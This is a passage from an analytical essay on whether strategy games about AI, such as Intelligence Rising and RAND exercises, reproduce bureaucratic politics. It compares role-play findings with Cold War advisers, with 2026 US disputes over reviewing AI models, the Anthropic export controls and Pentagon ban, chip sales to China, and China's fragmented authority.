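Allison's version of the saying was about real officials, as was Morton Halperin's. Halperin had worked in the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he argued that officials tend to equate the national interest with the health of their own organisation, including its budget, independence and the missions it considers most important.

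Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that this account underestimates a president's power to appoint senior officials, choose which of them to listen to and dismiss them. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made the related point, in their critique of Allison, that appointees who share the president's goals have less to disagree about, even if they hold different offices.

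Edward Rhodes tested the theory on the US Navy in 1994. Aviators, submariners and officers of surface ships form rival communities within the service, and each benefits when the Navy buys more of the equipment it uses. If officers argue for the community they come from, the Navy's choices should change when a submariner replaces an aviator as its leader. Rhodes found that the choices did not follow the leader's background in the way the theory predicts.

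Researchers can test this more broadly using the advice that American officials gave presidents during Cold War crises. Many of the records are now public, from Eisenhower's deliberations over the Taiwan Strait to Ford's during the fall of Saigon. Software can help researchers sort the advice by subject, by how much doubt it expresses and by how aggressive a response it favours. Civilian officials are the easiest to compare, because military advisers also bring combat experience and a direct concern for casualties.

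State Department officials were no less likely than Defense Department officials to favour military force, but they said much more about the adversary's politics, such as whether its leaders were united and how much its people would endure. They also expressed more uncertainty. Political conditions are usually harder to observe than the number of tanks or the location of a missile site, so part of their apparent caution comes from the subject they were discussing.

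These records contradict the simplest version of the saying, that defence officials are hawks and diplomats are doves. They do not settle whether people argue for their office, because they come from crises, when presidents were paying close attention and could punish an official who slanted advice. A dispute over which department will inspect AI laboratories gives officials more to gain for their own organisations and may never reach the president. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Advisors* that advisers' ideology and social surroundings, as well as their organisations, shape how they interpret events and which policies they promote.

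### Wanting and knowing

Real offices therefore seem to affect what people know at least as clearly as they affect what people want. Embassy staff hear about quarrels within a foreign government, while defence ministry staff count its missiles. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the parts of the American government best placed to judge Iraqi politics had little say. President George W. Bush went to war expecting stability to follow soon, and reportedly asked why the people of Basra were not cheering when coalition troops arrived.

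By contrast, the role-playing experiments gave everyone the same facts, and the participants still reached different conclusions. A strategy game that gives all its players the same briefing will reproduce that effect but leave out the effect that appears most clearly in the Cold War records.

A designer could add it by giving each official a different part of the briefing. In the takeover example, only the regulator might know that the company's latest model failed a safety test, and only the defence secretary might know how close China is to matching it. Even if both wanted the same outcome, they could recommend different policies until they shared what they knew.

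Comparing notes also helps to show why two officials disagree. If they agree once they have shared what they know, they disagreed because they had different information. If they still disagree, they may want different things, or each may be reading the shared evidence in a biased way. Biased reading is a realistic possibility, since the debaters' beliefs did not converge after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments.

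How well a government shares information depends on its rules. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, distinguishes integrated, fragmented and siloed institutions. Integrated institutions bring officials' information to the leader and make agencies compete and exchange information. Pakistan in the 1990s did only the first of these. Its Defence Committee of the Cabinet let officials brief the prime minister, but few mechanisms made them share information with each other beforehand. When Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, diplomats expected other countries to object, but the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, did not expect a strong reaction.

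*Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis* compares states around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that those that brought officials into the leader's decision-making tended to do better in international crises. This is a correlation, and leaders who feel secure enough to invite disagreement may also be more careful in other ways. Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, explains that many leaders reject this arrangement because the institutions that provide the best information also give officials the power to punish the leader.

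This result gives game designers a reason to doubt any rule that makes division purely a handicap, such as one that delays a divided state's decisions without giving it better information. Several offices with different information may take longer to decide than one player would, but they may also stop the president from making a serious mistake.

### Who gets the job

Officials are not assigned to their offices at random, so even a perfect record of their recommendations would not show how their offices influenced them. Research on lawyers has the same problem. Practising lawyers overestimate their clients' chances, but as Spamann notes, they also choose which side to work for. In a study of real pay negotiations for American schoolteachers, biased judgments by the union and the school board were correlated with failed talks. Autor lists reasons for caution, including that the negotiators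 may have been speaking strategically and that a third factor may have caused both the bias and the failures.

Selection can hide an office's effect as well as exaggerate it. Suppose that running the defence department makes a person 15 percentage points more likely to recommend force than running the State Department, and that presidents, knowing this, choose defence secretaries who start out 15 points less likely to recommend it than their secretaries of state. The two departments would then recommend force equally often, as they did in the Cold War. A game that assigned the same offices at random would show a 15-point gap, which would be an accurate measure of the office's effect but would not match how often the real departments recommend force.

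The real gap could equally be larger than in a game with random assignment, if people who already favour force seek careers in defence. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) accordingly includes the criteria leaders use to select officials among the main dimensions of its review. A designer representing a particular government should therefore ask whom its president would appoint, and perhaps let the president's player choose.

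An office's influence can also change over time. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, argue that this influence depends on how difficult it is for leaders to supervise their officials. When domestic politics takes up more of a leader's time, officials have more freedom, and their own preferences and abilities affect foreign policy more. On this view, Krasner could be right about a president who is watching, and Halperin about one who is busy. A game could represent the difference by giving the president an election to fight in only some rounds.

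### When is a role effect an artifact?

Suppose that players randomly assigned the defence post become more hawkish than players assigned the State Department. Although the assigned role caused this difference, it is an artifact of the game only to the extent that its size or direction differs from the effect in a real government. Real offices may also bias the people who hold them, and if they do, a game that removed all such bias would be less realistic.

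The Cold War records provide a benchmark for which way players argue. Players who consistently make the defence secretary the hawk and the diplomat the dove in a military crisis are probably acting out a stereotype. If the diplomat instead asks about factions in Beijing while the defence secretary asks about missiles, their behaviour is closer to that of real officials.

The benchmark for the size of the effect is much weaker. The debaters' bias was about a fifth of the laboratory average, which suggests that simple experiments exaggerate it. But a debater holds a position for an afternoon, while an official may hold an office for years, with staff who supply arguments for it and a career that depends on its success. Those pressures could make the real effect larger than anything in a game. It could also be smaller, because officials meet the same colleagues every week and face consequences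 for being unreasonable.

### Do role-players predict real decisions?

A more direct way to judge role-playing is to check whether its results match what happened. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green did this in 2002 with six real conflicts. Green described each conflict to game theorists and to people who simply gave their opinion, and both tried to predict the decision that ended it. Other groups took the parts of the people involved and tried to reach a decision by dealing with one another.

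| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Interacting role-players | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Much of the advantage seems to come from interaction. Avin and colleagues cite later research by Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in which experts and novices both predicted badly when they were asked only to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted did much better. Avin and colleagues explain that it is difficult to work out alone how several people with conflicting goals will react to each other.

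These results are encouraging for strategy games, but they have limits. Six conflicts is a small sample however many groups play them, because a misleading description of one conflict would affect every forecast about it. Each role-playing forecast also took about six people, compared with fewer than two for each unaided one, so some of the advantage could come from group discussion rather than the roles. The organisers knew how the conflicts had ended and could have unintentionally included hints in the role descriptions.

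The game theorists' score measures how well 21 people predicted the outcomes, not how well a carefully built payoff model with good information about each party could have predicted them. The comparison also did not test whether splitting one party among several players improves forecasts, so a role-play with a single player for each government might predict just as well as one with a full cabinet.

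At a success rate of 64 per cent, a single play still gives the wrong answer more than a third of the time. Games about advanced AI are probably less accurate, because the arrival of superhuman AI has no recent parallel, unlike the conflicts in Green's study.

### A test with four versions

An experiment could separate the explanations by having different groups play the same scenario under slightly different conditions. The takeover of an AI company would work well as the scenario, because a group can settle it in one session and the result is easy to record. China's moves and the facilitator's rulings would follow a script, so only the American side would vary.

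In one version, a single player would decide for the United States. In another, four players would decide together, sharing one goal and one result. The other two versions would divide the state among a president, a defence secretary, a regulator and a company's chief executive, with the posts assigned at random. In one of these, players would learn their posts before reading the briefing. In the other, they would read it first, write down which policy they favoured and how likely they thought it was to succeed, and then learn their posts.

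| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| One player and four with a shared goal | The effect of having more people |
| Four with a shared goal and four who learn their offices after reading | The effect of separate offices and goals |
| Offices learned after reading and offices learned before | The effect of an office on how people read evidence |

If teams with a shared goal were as slow as divided governments, the delay would come from group discussion rather than bureaucracy. If disputes appeared only among players who knew their offices while reading the briefing, an organiser could remove most of them by telling players their offices afterwards. The organiser should then hesitate to present the disputes as a finding about governments. A fifth version could give each office different facts, to test whether disputes ended once players shared those facts.

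Besides recording decisions, delays and objections, the researchers could measure traits that might make some players more biased than others. For example, Stark and Milyavsky tested whether a desire for clear answers affected how strongly 468 law students favoured the side they represented.

The main obstacle is the number of games needed. If failure rates differed as much as they did in the 1995 lawsuit experiment (28 per cent against 6 per cent), researchers would need about 45 games of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If the true difference were half as large, they would need about 130 of each. Intelligence Rising produced 43 games in almost four years, so a short format such as RAND's two-hour exercise would be more practical. The players' written judgments would provide more data per game if they wrote them before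 talking to one another.

Such an experiment would show what causes friction in the game. To connect the result to governments, researchers could repeat it with former officials, giving some their old department and others a different one. If former defence officials argued the same way in either role, the cause would be who joins the department or what they learn there. The office itself would be responsible if their arguments changed with the role. Researchers could also base the scenario on a past decision, disguise it, and check which version of the game came closest to what the real government did.

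## Has the United States government behaved this way over advanced AI?

In 2026 the United States government argued over whether to review AI models before release, banned a supplier that one of its own intelligence agencies relied on, and kept debating which chips to sell to China. Researchers could ask former officials to replay one of these decisions. The record can't isolate how holding office affects a person's behavior, but it can show whether real officials delay, quarrel over authority and reverse one another's decisions as players do.

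### An order that took two attempts

For its first year, the second Trump administration treated AI safety rules as a mistake. Trump began the term by revoking Joe Biden's order that required companies to test new models and share the results with the government before release, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. The Commerce Department kept a small testing centre for models that companies chose to submit, but removed "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025.

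Anthropic's Mythos model disrupted this policy in spring 2026. The White House opposed the company's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120 because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early May, officials were discussing an executive order that might create a formal government review of new models.

Then the work slowed. According to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, officials disagreed with each other, and Trump's trip to Beijing that week left little time to settle anything. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was studying a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning the approval that new medicines need. Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, quickly played this down, and Hassett retreated. The testing centre announced new agreements with AI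 companies, but days later it had to take the page down, and its staff got no explanation.

The trip to Beijing slowed the White House much as the limit of two policy actions slows a government team in Intelligence Rising.

The president's supporters were also divided. On 18 May, Axios published a letter in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) in which Steve Bannon and other loyalists asked Trump to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Two days later, the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the following afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

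*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation largely to a call that morning from David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI "czar" earlier in the year and now co-chaired a council of science advisers. Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead. One official said Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody".

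The draft was mild. A developer could ask whether its model was advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and could then give the government access up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, would lead the classified tests that set the threshold. Most of the other provisions directed the government to improve its own cyber defences.

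Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with keeping the review voluntary, limiting it to advanced models and cutting the 90 days to 30. It says Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a sentence saying the order authorised no mandatory licensing. But the review was already voluntary in the leaked May draft, and Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the same sentence from that draft. The clearest difference between the two versions is the cut from 90 days to 30.

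RAND's exercises end when the Principals Committee makes its recommendation. By that standard, the government had finished deciding on 20 May, before the most consequential phone call.

### What each office wanted

The table shows what the main participants pushed for, as far as reporters could establish it, and what the signed order contained.

| Participant | Pushed for | In the June order |
|---|---|---|
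| Commerce's testing centre | Its own agreements to test companies' models | No mention of the centre, but a part for its parent institute |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | A process that companies would accept | A voluntary framework |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | Quick protection for banks and infrastructure | A clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury |
| National Economic Council | No licensing, although its director had suggested drug-style reviews | A statement that the order authorises no licensing |
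| Intelligence agencies | A leading part in testing | A part for the NSA in classified tests of hacking ability |
| David Sacks | Short, voluntary reviews, for advanced models only | All of these |

The intelligence agencies' position is the least certain of these. An industry source described to Axios a tug-of-war over whether Commerce or the security agencies should test models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* calls it a "knife fight" with those agencies on one side. Neither account quotes anyone from the agencies on what they wanted.

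Bessent and Cairncross quarrelled over who was in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed about "their respective lanes" and that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect the financial system. By mid-June the dispute had worsened, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

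RAND's published reports contain hardly any disputes like this. Real officials had one within weeks, over a less dramatic problem than a robot insurgency. This makes it more likely that the committees in RAND's games seemed to agree because the players roleplayed only lightly, or because the notes left such arguments out.

The Commerce Department had less reason to fight over the order. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, already had early access to new models through the testing centre, and WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* says this was partly why he played only a minimal role. The outcome may have left him worse off. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* notes that the order never mentions the centre, although the government had been testing models there since Biden's presidency.

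The draft also skipped the interagency process, in which departments normally comment before a text reaches the president, according to a Politico report relayed in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). Cairncross's office did consult OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which gave feedback and named wording they could not accept. These consultations resemble the company bargaining in Intelligence Rising, except that nobody in the game has to choose between consulting a company and consulting a colleague.

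### A shutdown in a day

Ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing power, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards that could help with cyberattacks, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day, according to Fortune (2026).

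Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and the newest version of Mythos, and did not explain the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

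Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick had phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Trump's instructions to announce the letter. Amodei then realised that the controls effectively meant taking the models offline, and he rang back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The letter required a licence for any foreign person to use the models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

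The Commerce Department acted through a letter informing one company that it needed an export licence, which helps explain the speed. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but such a letter does not require their formal sign-off. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Using a letter therefore let Commerce bypass three departments that might have objected or asked for time.

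Kessler also insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. That is compatible with Fortune's account, since Jassy's call could have started the process and the government's own tests could have settled the decision. A US official told Axios that the government did run tests. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

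The rules of Intelligence Rising make it hard for an American government to control a company. Here the company lost within a day, and most of the bargaining, which lasted almost three weeks, came afterwards. According to DW, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and fix security risks proactively. The government began with a threat and then withdrew it in exchange for cooperation. A game could easily miss this order of events if its players must negotiate before they act.

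Sacks had helped to secure an order without licences, but the episode also weakened that win. By mid-June Axios was describing the export controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime". Sacks defended them at first, saying that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to cooperate (Fortune, 2026). But when the White House asked OpenAI later that month to delay the broad release of its GPT-5.6 model, Sacks publicly warned against abandoning the president's pro-innovation strategy (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

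### Who runs the testing centre?

When the House committee asked who had assessed the risks of Anthropic's models, Kessler pointed to the testing centre. The centre was poorly prepared for that work. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director.

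By early September, Lutnick's Commerce Department was competing with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. Commerce had legal powers, including export controls, while one person familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed the science office as "thinkers". Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, saw the split in the programme of an international meeting in North Carolina, where Kratsios led the first day and Lutnick was the most prominent figure on the second. The White House had finished a framework for reviewing some models before release but had not published it, and officials were still debating whether to create a new regulatory body.

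Trump spoke about AI repeatedly in September but did not settle these arguments. On 13 September, he accepted that some regulation was needed but offered no specifics and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Later that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) judged agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable that year.

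In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it and have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, as the other head. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also joined (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group was to consult widely, including with religious organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

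Trump added another body, led by two officials whose agencies had not been the main rivals, instead of ending the dispute between departments by picking a winner. This may still produce a settled policy, but it also gave everyone a reason to wait for up to four months.

Meanwhile, the contest over the testing centre continued. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move, while a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

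In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre remained part of Commerce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, adds that the centre still had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared the White House would soften findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

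Most games leave out a regulator, but this omission looks less serious after the testing centre's experience that year than it did in the voting example. The centre was the closest thing to a regulator, yet it had little independent voice, and other offices fought over who would control it. A designer could make the centre a resource that players compete for, with the power to report a dangerous model or keep quiet about it.

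### A ban with exceptions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began before Mythos. Anthropic refused to change its contract to allow the military "all lawful use" of its models and wanted to keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, gave it six months to hand over its work and wrote, "This decision is final", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

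The dispute suggests that players in Intelligence Rising were being realistic when their companies objected to weapons work. But conflicts in the game usually ended in a refusal or a deal, while in the real dispute the government tried to punish the company for refusing.

Hegseth's first announcement barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts. Memos obtained by Breaking Defense show how the order then reached the companies that had to obey it (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

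| Date | Office | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Defence secretary | Announces the ban online | 27 August |
| 6 March | Pentagon's chief information officer | Sends a memo allowing 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | The same official | Sends a nearly identical memo, restarting the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | Air Force | Issues its own order, less than a page long | |
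| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory | Writes to its contractors | 1 September |

The Air Force took 49 days to pass on the April memo, and the laboratory sent its letter 49 days after that, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory had set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to leave itself time for paperwork. Some contractors had heard earlier, but those who learned from the letter had 54 days to find and remove every use of Anthropic's software, including any hidden inside other companies' products.

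This could happen without any official opposing the ban, because each level wrote its own instructions and added its own margin. Games rarely reproduce this kind of delay, which Allison attributed to organisational routines. A simple rule could add it by making an order to a large department take effect a turn late, with a deadline that someone else has changed.

Meanwhile, the NSA was using Mythos to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products and the Pentagon's own systems, and testing whether the model could break into protected foreign networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was relying on a company that another part of the department was trying to remove. Platformer described one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another worked to spread them through the government.

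*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos despite the ban. A recently departed senior official said that cutting it off would have been "unilateral disarmament". Within a month of the July letter, contractors heard that they could ignore it for now. The NSA's need for the model and Anthropic's lawsuits both gave the Pentagon reason to hesitate, but that doesn't prove that either caused the hesitation.

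Then the two sides of the government contradicted each other openly. In late August, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the government to lift the ban. On 2 September, Lutnick said Anthropic had "gotten religion" and resolved its differences with the administration. The next day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, without mentioning the court ruling. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) notes that the two officials were partly discussing different disputes, since Lutnick had worked with Anthropic on the June export controls.

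A rival government watching this would have had trouble working out American policy. A ban described as final had been narrowed, delayed and partly suspended, and a judge had ruled against it. Intelligence Rising's facilitators were right that American courts can obstruct a government's attempt to control a company, but the judge acted six months after the announcement. By then the ban had affected the company and its customers, and a single dice roll for a lawsuit would leave out those effects.

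### Chips for China

Congress took little part in the arguments over model review. It was more involved in the dispute over selling AI chips to China, which had begun earlier.

In April 2025, the Commerce Department started requiring a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. Sales stopped. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 per cent.

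Many members of Congress wanted American companies to sell China fewer chips. The Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers first. Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and the final version left it out. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a separate bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales.

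In Putnam's terms, the president was enlarging the set of deals he could offer China, and these legislators were trying to shrink it. Trump had the easier task, because he could use existing licensing rules, whereas Congress had to pass a law, possibly over his veto. By Schelling's argument, a president could benefit somewhat from a hostile legislature, because he could tell Beijing that Congress would not let him sell more. But he could hardly say so convincingly after persuading Congress to leave the matter to him, and a foreign government would also want to know how long such permission would last.

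Commerce's position was unclear. Kessler's bureau had added no organisation to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to a think tank, yet it was asking Congress for 147 per cent more money for enforcement. At the July hearing, both Republicans and Democrats challenged Kessler. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why the bureau had not acted on a letter in which four committee chairmen named high-risk industries, including chipmaking equipment. In September, the administration was still debating what should replace Biden's rule on exports of advanced chips and models.

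Officials also disagreed about what the controls achieved. Supporters hoped to protect a lead of about six months over China in AI models. Others thought Chinese companies would buy the chips on the black market or work harder on their own. People who want the same outcome could hold either view, so this argument resembles the factual disagreements in RAND's exercises more than a turf dispute.

Nvidia's interests differ from those of the companies in most games. An AI developer wants government contracts and the freedom to release its models, and it usually gains if its Chinese rivals are short of chips, whereas a chipmaker gains from selling to those rivals. A game with one seat for "the companies" would hide that conflict. The industry's influence also extended beyond chips. In *黃仁勳、祖克柏聯手擋監管！白宮驚爆AI內鬥*, a Taiwanese account of a Wall Street Journal report, 沈 (2026) writes that Huang opposed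 AI regulation alongside Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in September.

### Access without an office

Sacks, Jassy and Bessent mattered because the president or his staff would take their calls. Sacks had more effect on the June order than most of the officials responsible for it, though he did not hold a full-time government post. Jassy ran a private company. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, but the White House sent Jassy to him.

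In games with named roles, a player's influence comes mainly from the office they hold, so a player without formal powers tends to have little to do. A player in Sacks's position would have had no AI research, and no authority over AI except through the president.

Influence also shifted among officials who kept their jobs. People familiar with the matter told Axios that Lutnick had once been out of favour for going off message in interviews and not knowing exactly what his department controlled. The letter to Anthropic restored his standing within days, and soon he was beside Trump at an international summit. Wiles, a political strategist who had seldom dealt with AI, helped reopen contact with Anthropic because she took Bessent's worries about the financial system seriously.

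Several officials took positions that would not be expected from their titles. In 2025, Lutnick said that standards imposed in the name of security would no longer limit innovators. A year later, he signed the letter that took two of the leading models offline. Hassett led an economic office, which might be expected to resist regulation, but he suggested reviews like those for new drugs. His deputy worked to rule out compulsory reviews.

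Bessent, as Treasury secretary, pressed for faster action on dangerous software, which makes sense given that banks would be among the victims. This fits the Cold War records, in which officials' posts predicted what they talked about better than whether they favoured force. A player might have come fairly close to Bessent's position by asking what could go wrong with the banks, but would have got it wrong by assuming that the Treasury favours business.

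### How far to trust the accounts

The signed order, the Pentagon's memos, Kessler's testimony and Michael's post are documents or public statements, and they establish that the government changed its order, moved its deadlines and contradicted itself. The evidence for why it did so is weaker, because most of it comes from anonymous sources who often favored one side.

Press accounts differ on the Pentagon's part in the executive order. Politico's sources placed Hegseth and Michael among the "AI hawks" pushing for tighter limits on models like Mythos. WIRED's sources said the Pentagon had taken a lesser role and that Michael mainly wanted early access to new models. Michael may have wanted both, or his interest may have changed between the interviews, but a game designer writing his role sheet would produce a different character from each account.

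Reporters also disagree about how many sides there were. Politico found three camps and The Next Web a different three, while the Wall Street Journal reported two in September. A senior White House official told WIRED that the debate over what to do about China's freely available models was an argument "with ten sides". Reporters describe camps partly to make a complicated story readable, and a game that turned those camps into teams would repeat the simplification.

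Conflict also makes a better news story than cooperation. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible safeguards. Most of those meetings never became news. Sources in Curi's report from North Carolina disagreed over whether better coordination would have brought Elon Musk there in person, and one said he had always planned to appear by video. White House spokespeople called the reports of division false and said the president's team was working closely together, but they would probably have said so even if the reports were true. Many of the articles also repeat a few original reports, so there are fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests.

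There is still evidence of quarrels, since the public contradictions over Anthropic did not depend on anonymous sources. But the record cannot show how often American officials disagree, just as the facilitators' memories could not show how often players did.

The larger limitation is that all these episodes come from one administration. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that it had no reliable process for settling disputes over advanced AI, and that policy depended on whom the president had spoken to last. Under a president who made departments comment on every draft, the same offices would have produced more delay and fewer surprises. Sacks's call might have mattered less, and the June shutdown would probably have taken longer. A designer who uses 2026 as a model should therefore include the president's way of working on the role sheet, next to the president's goals, and vary it between runs.

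## Does China act as the single player that games make it?

In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and Tencent usually planned their turns together, and China looked steadier than the United States. The real Tencent has had more trouble with its government. By August 2026, it had received about 10,000 of the 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips that American officials had cleared it to buy. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, "Beijing" wanted the company to keep the rest outside mainland China so that domestic chipmakers could grow.

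"Beijing" is the kind of shorthand Allison warned about. Several Chinese offices had a say in these purchases, and they did not all tell companies the same thing.

### Ministries that cannot give each other orders

Political scientists call this kind of division fragmented authoritarianism, a term Brødsgaard traces to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. One party rules and voters cannot remove it, but the ministries, commissions and provinces below the top leaders share authority, have conflicting interests and have to bargain.

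Much of the bargaining happens because a Chinese ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can command the other. Suppose the industry ministry wants a province to close a half-empty data centre, and the governor, who promised jobs there, refuses. The data centre stays open until the ministry offers something the province accepts in return, or persuades a superior they share, such as the State Council (China's cabinet) or the party leadership, to settle the dispute in its favour.

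Top leaders have the authority to settle any dispute in this system, but they don't have time to settle them all. If they can handle ten a month and their subordinates send them twelve, 24 will be waiting after a year. Giving the leaders more authority does not reduce this backlog, and may increase it if officials stop settling disputes among themselves.

Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about the 1980s, when leaders were deliberately handing power to ministries and provinces. Some scholars still see a similar process, even in foreign and security policy. An interviewee in *A political give and take*, published by the Chinese business school CKGSB, describes policy as the product of "bargaining, lobbying, accommodation, distortion and even defiance" among groups within the party and the state.

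### What Xi Jinping changed

After Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, he made more use of party commissions, which regularly bring the heads of equal-ranking ministries together under a senior leader. Earlier leaders had similar bodies, called leading small groups, but Xi added more, chaired several himself and turned some into permanent commissions in 2018. In 2023, the party created a commission for science and technology.

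The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes in *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Xi has systematically centralised decisions in every policy area. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Embedded Authoritarianism in the Xi Jinping Era* likewise argues that he has fundamentally transformed the old system of bargaining, partly by extending party networks throughout the military, energy and technology sectors.

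Others think this goes too far. The Diplomat's *The Power* (2023) argues that even Xi cannot fully carry out his preferred policies. Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, points out that the party's hierarchy has hardly changed since before Xi. *Integrated Fragmentation and the Role of Leading Small Groups* adopts Brødsgaard's middle position that the offices remain divided but the leading groups coordinate them.

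Both sides can be right about different parts of a decision. A commission can decide that China will make its own advanced chips, but somebody still has to work out how many foreign chips a company may import in the meantime. Ministries with different responsibilities are likely to disagree about that.

A clear national priority can still lead to poorly coordinated action by the provinces. In July 2025, Xi asked officials whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. The next month, the national planning ministry warned against disorderly competition in AI and promised better planning, as Fortune (2025) reported. Too many provinces had followed the same signal from the centre, and none had the authority to tell the others to stop.

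### Who decides on AI?

No single ministry runs Chinese AI policy. The main bodies and their responsibilities are:

| Body | Main responsibilities for AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data security, registration of public AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | National plans, major investments, industrial self-reliance |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Chip, telecoms and software industries |
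| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and research ethics |
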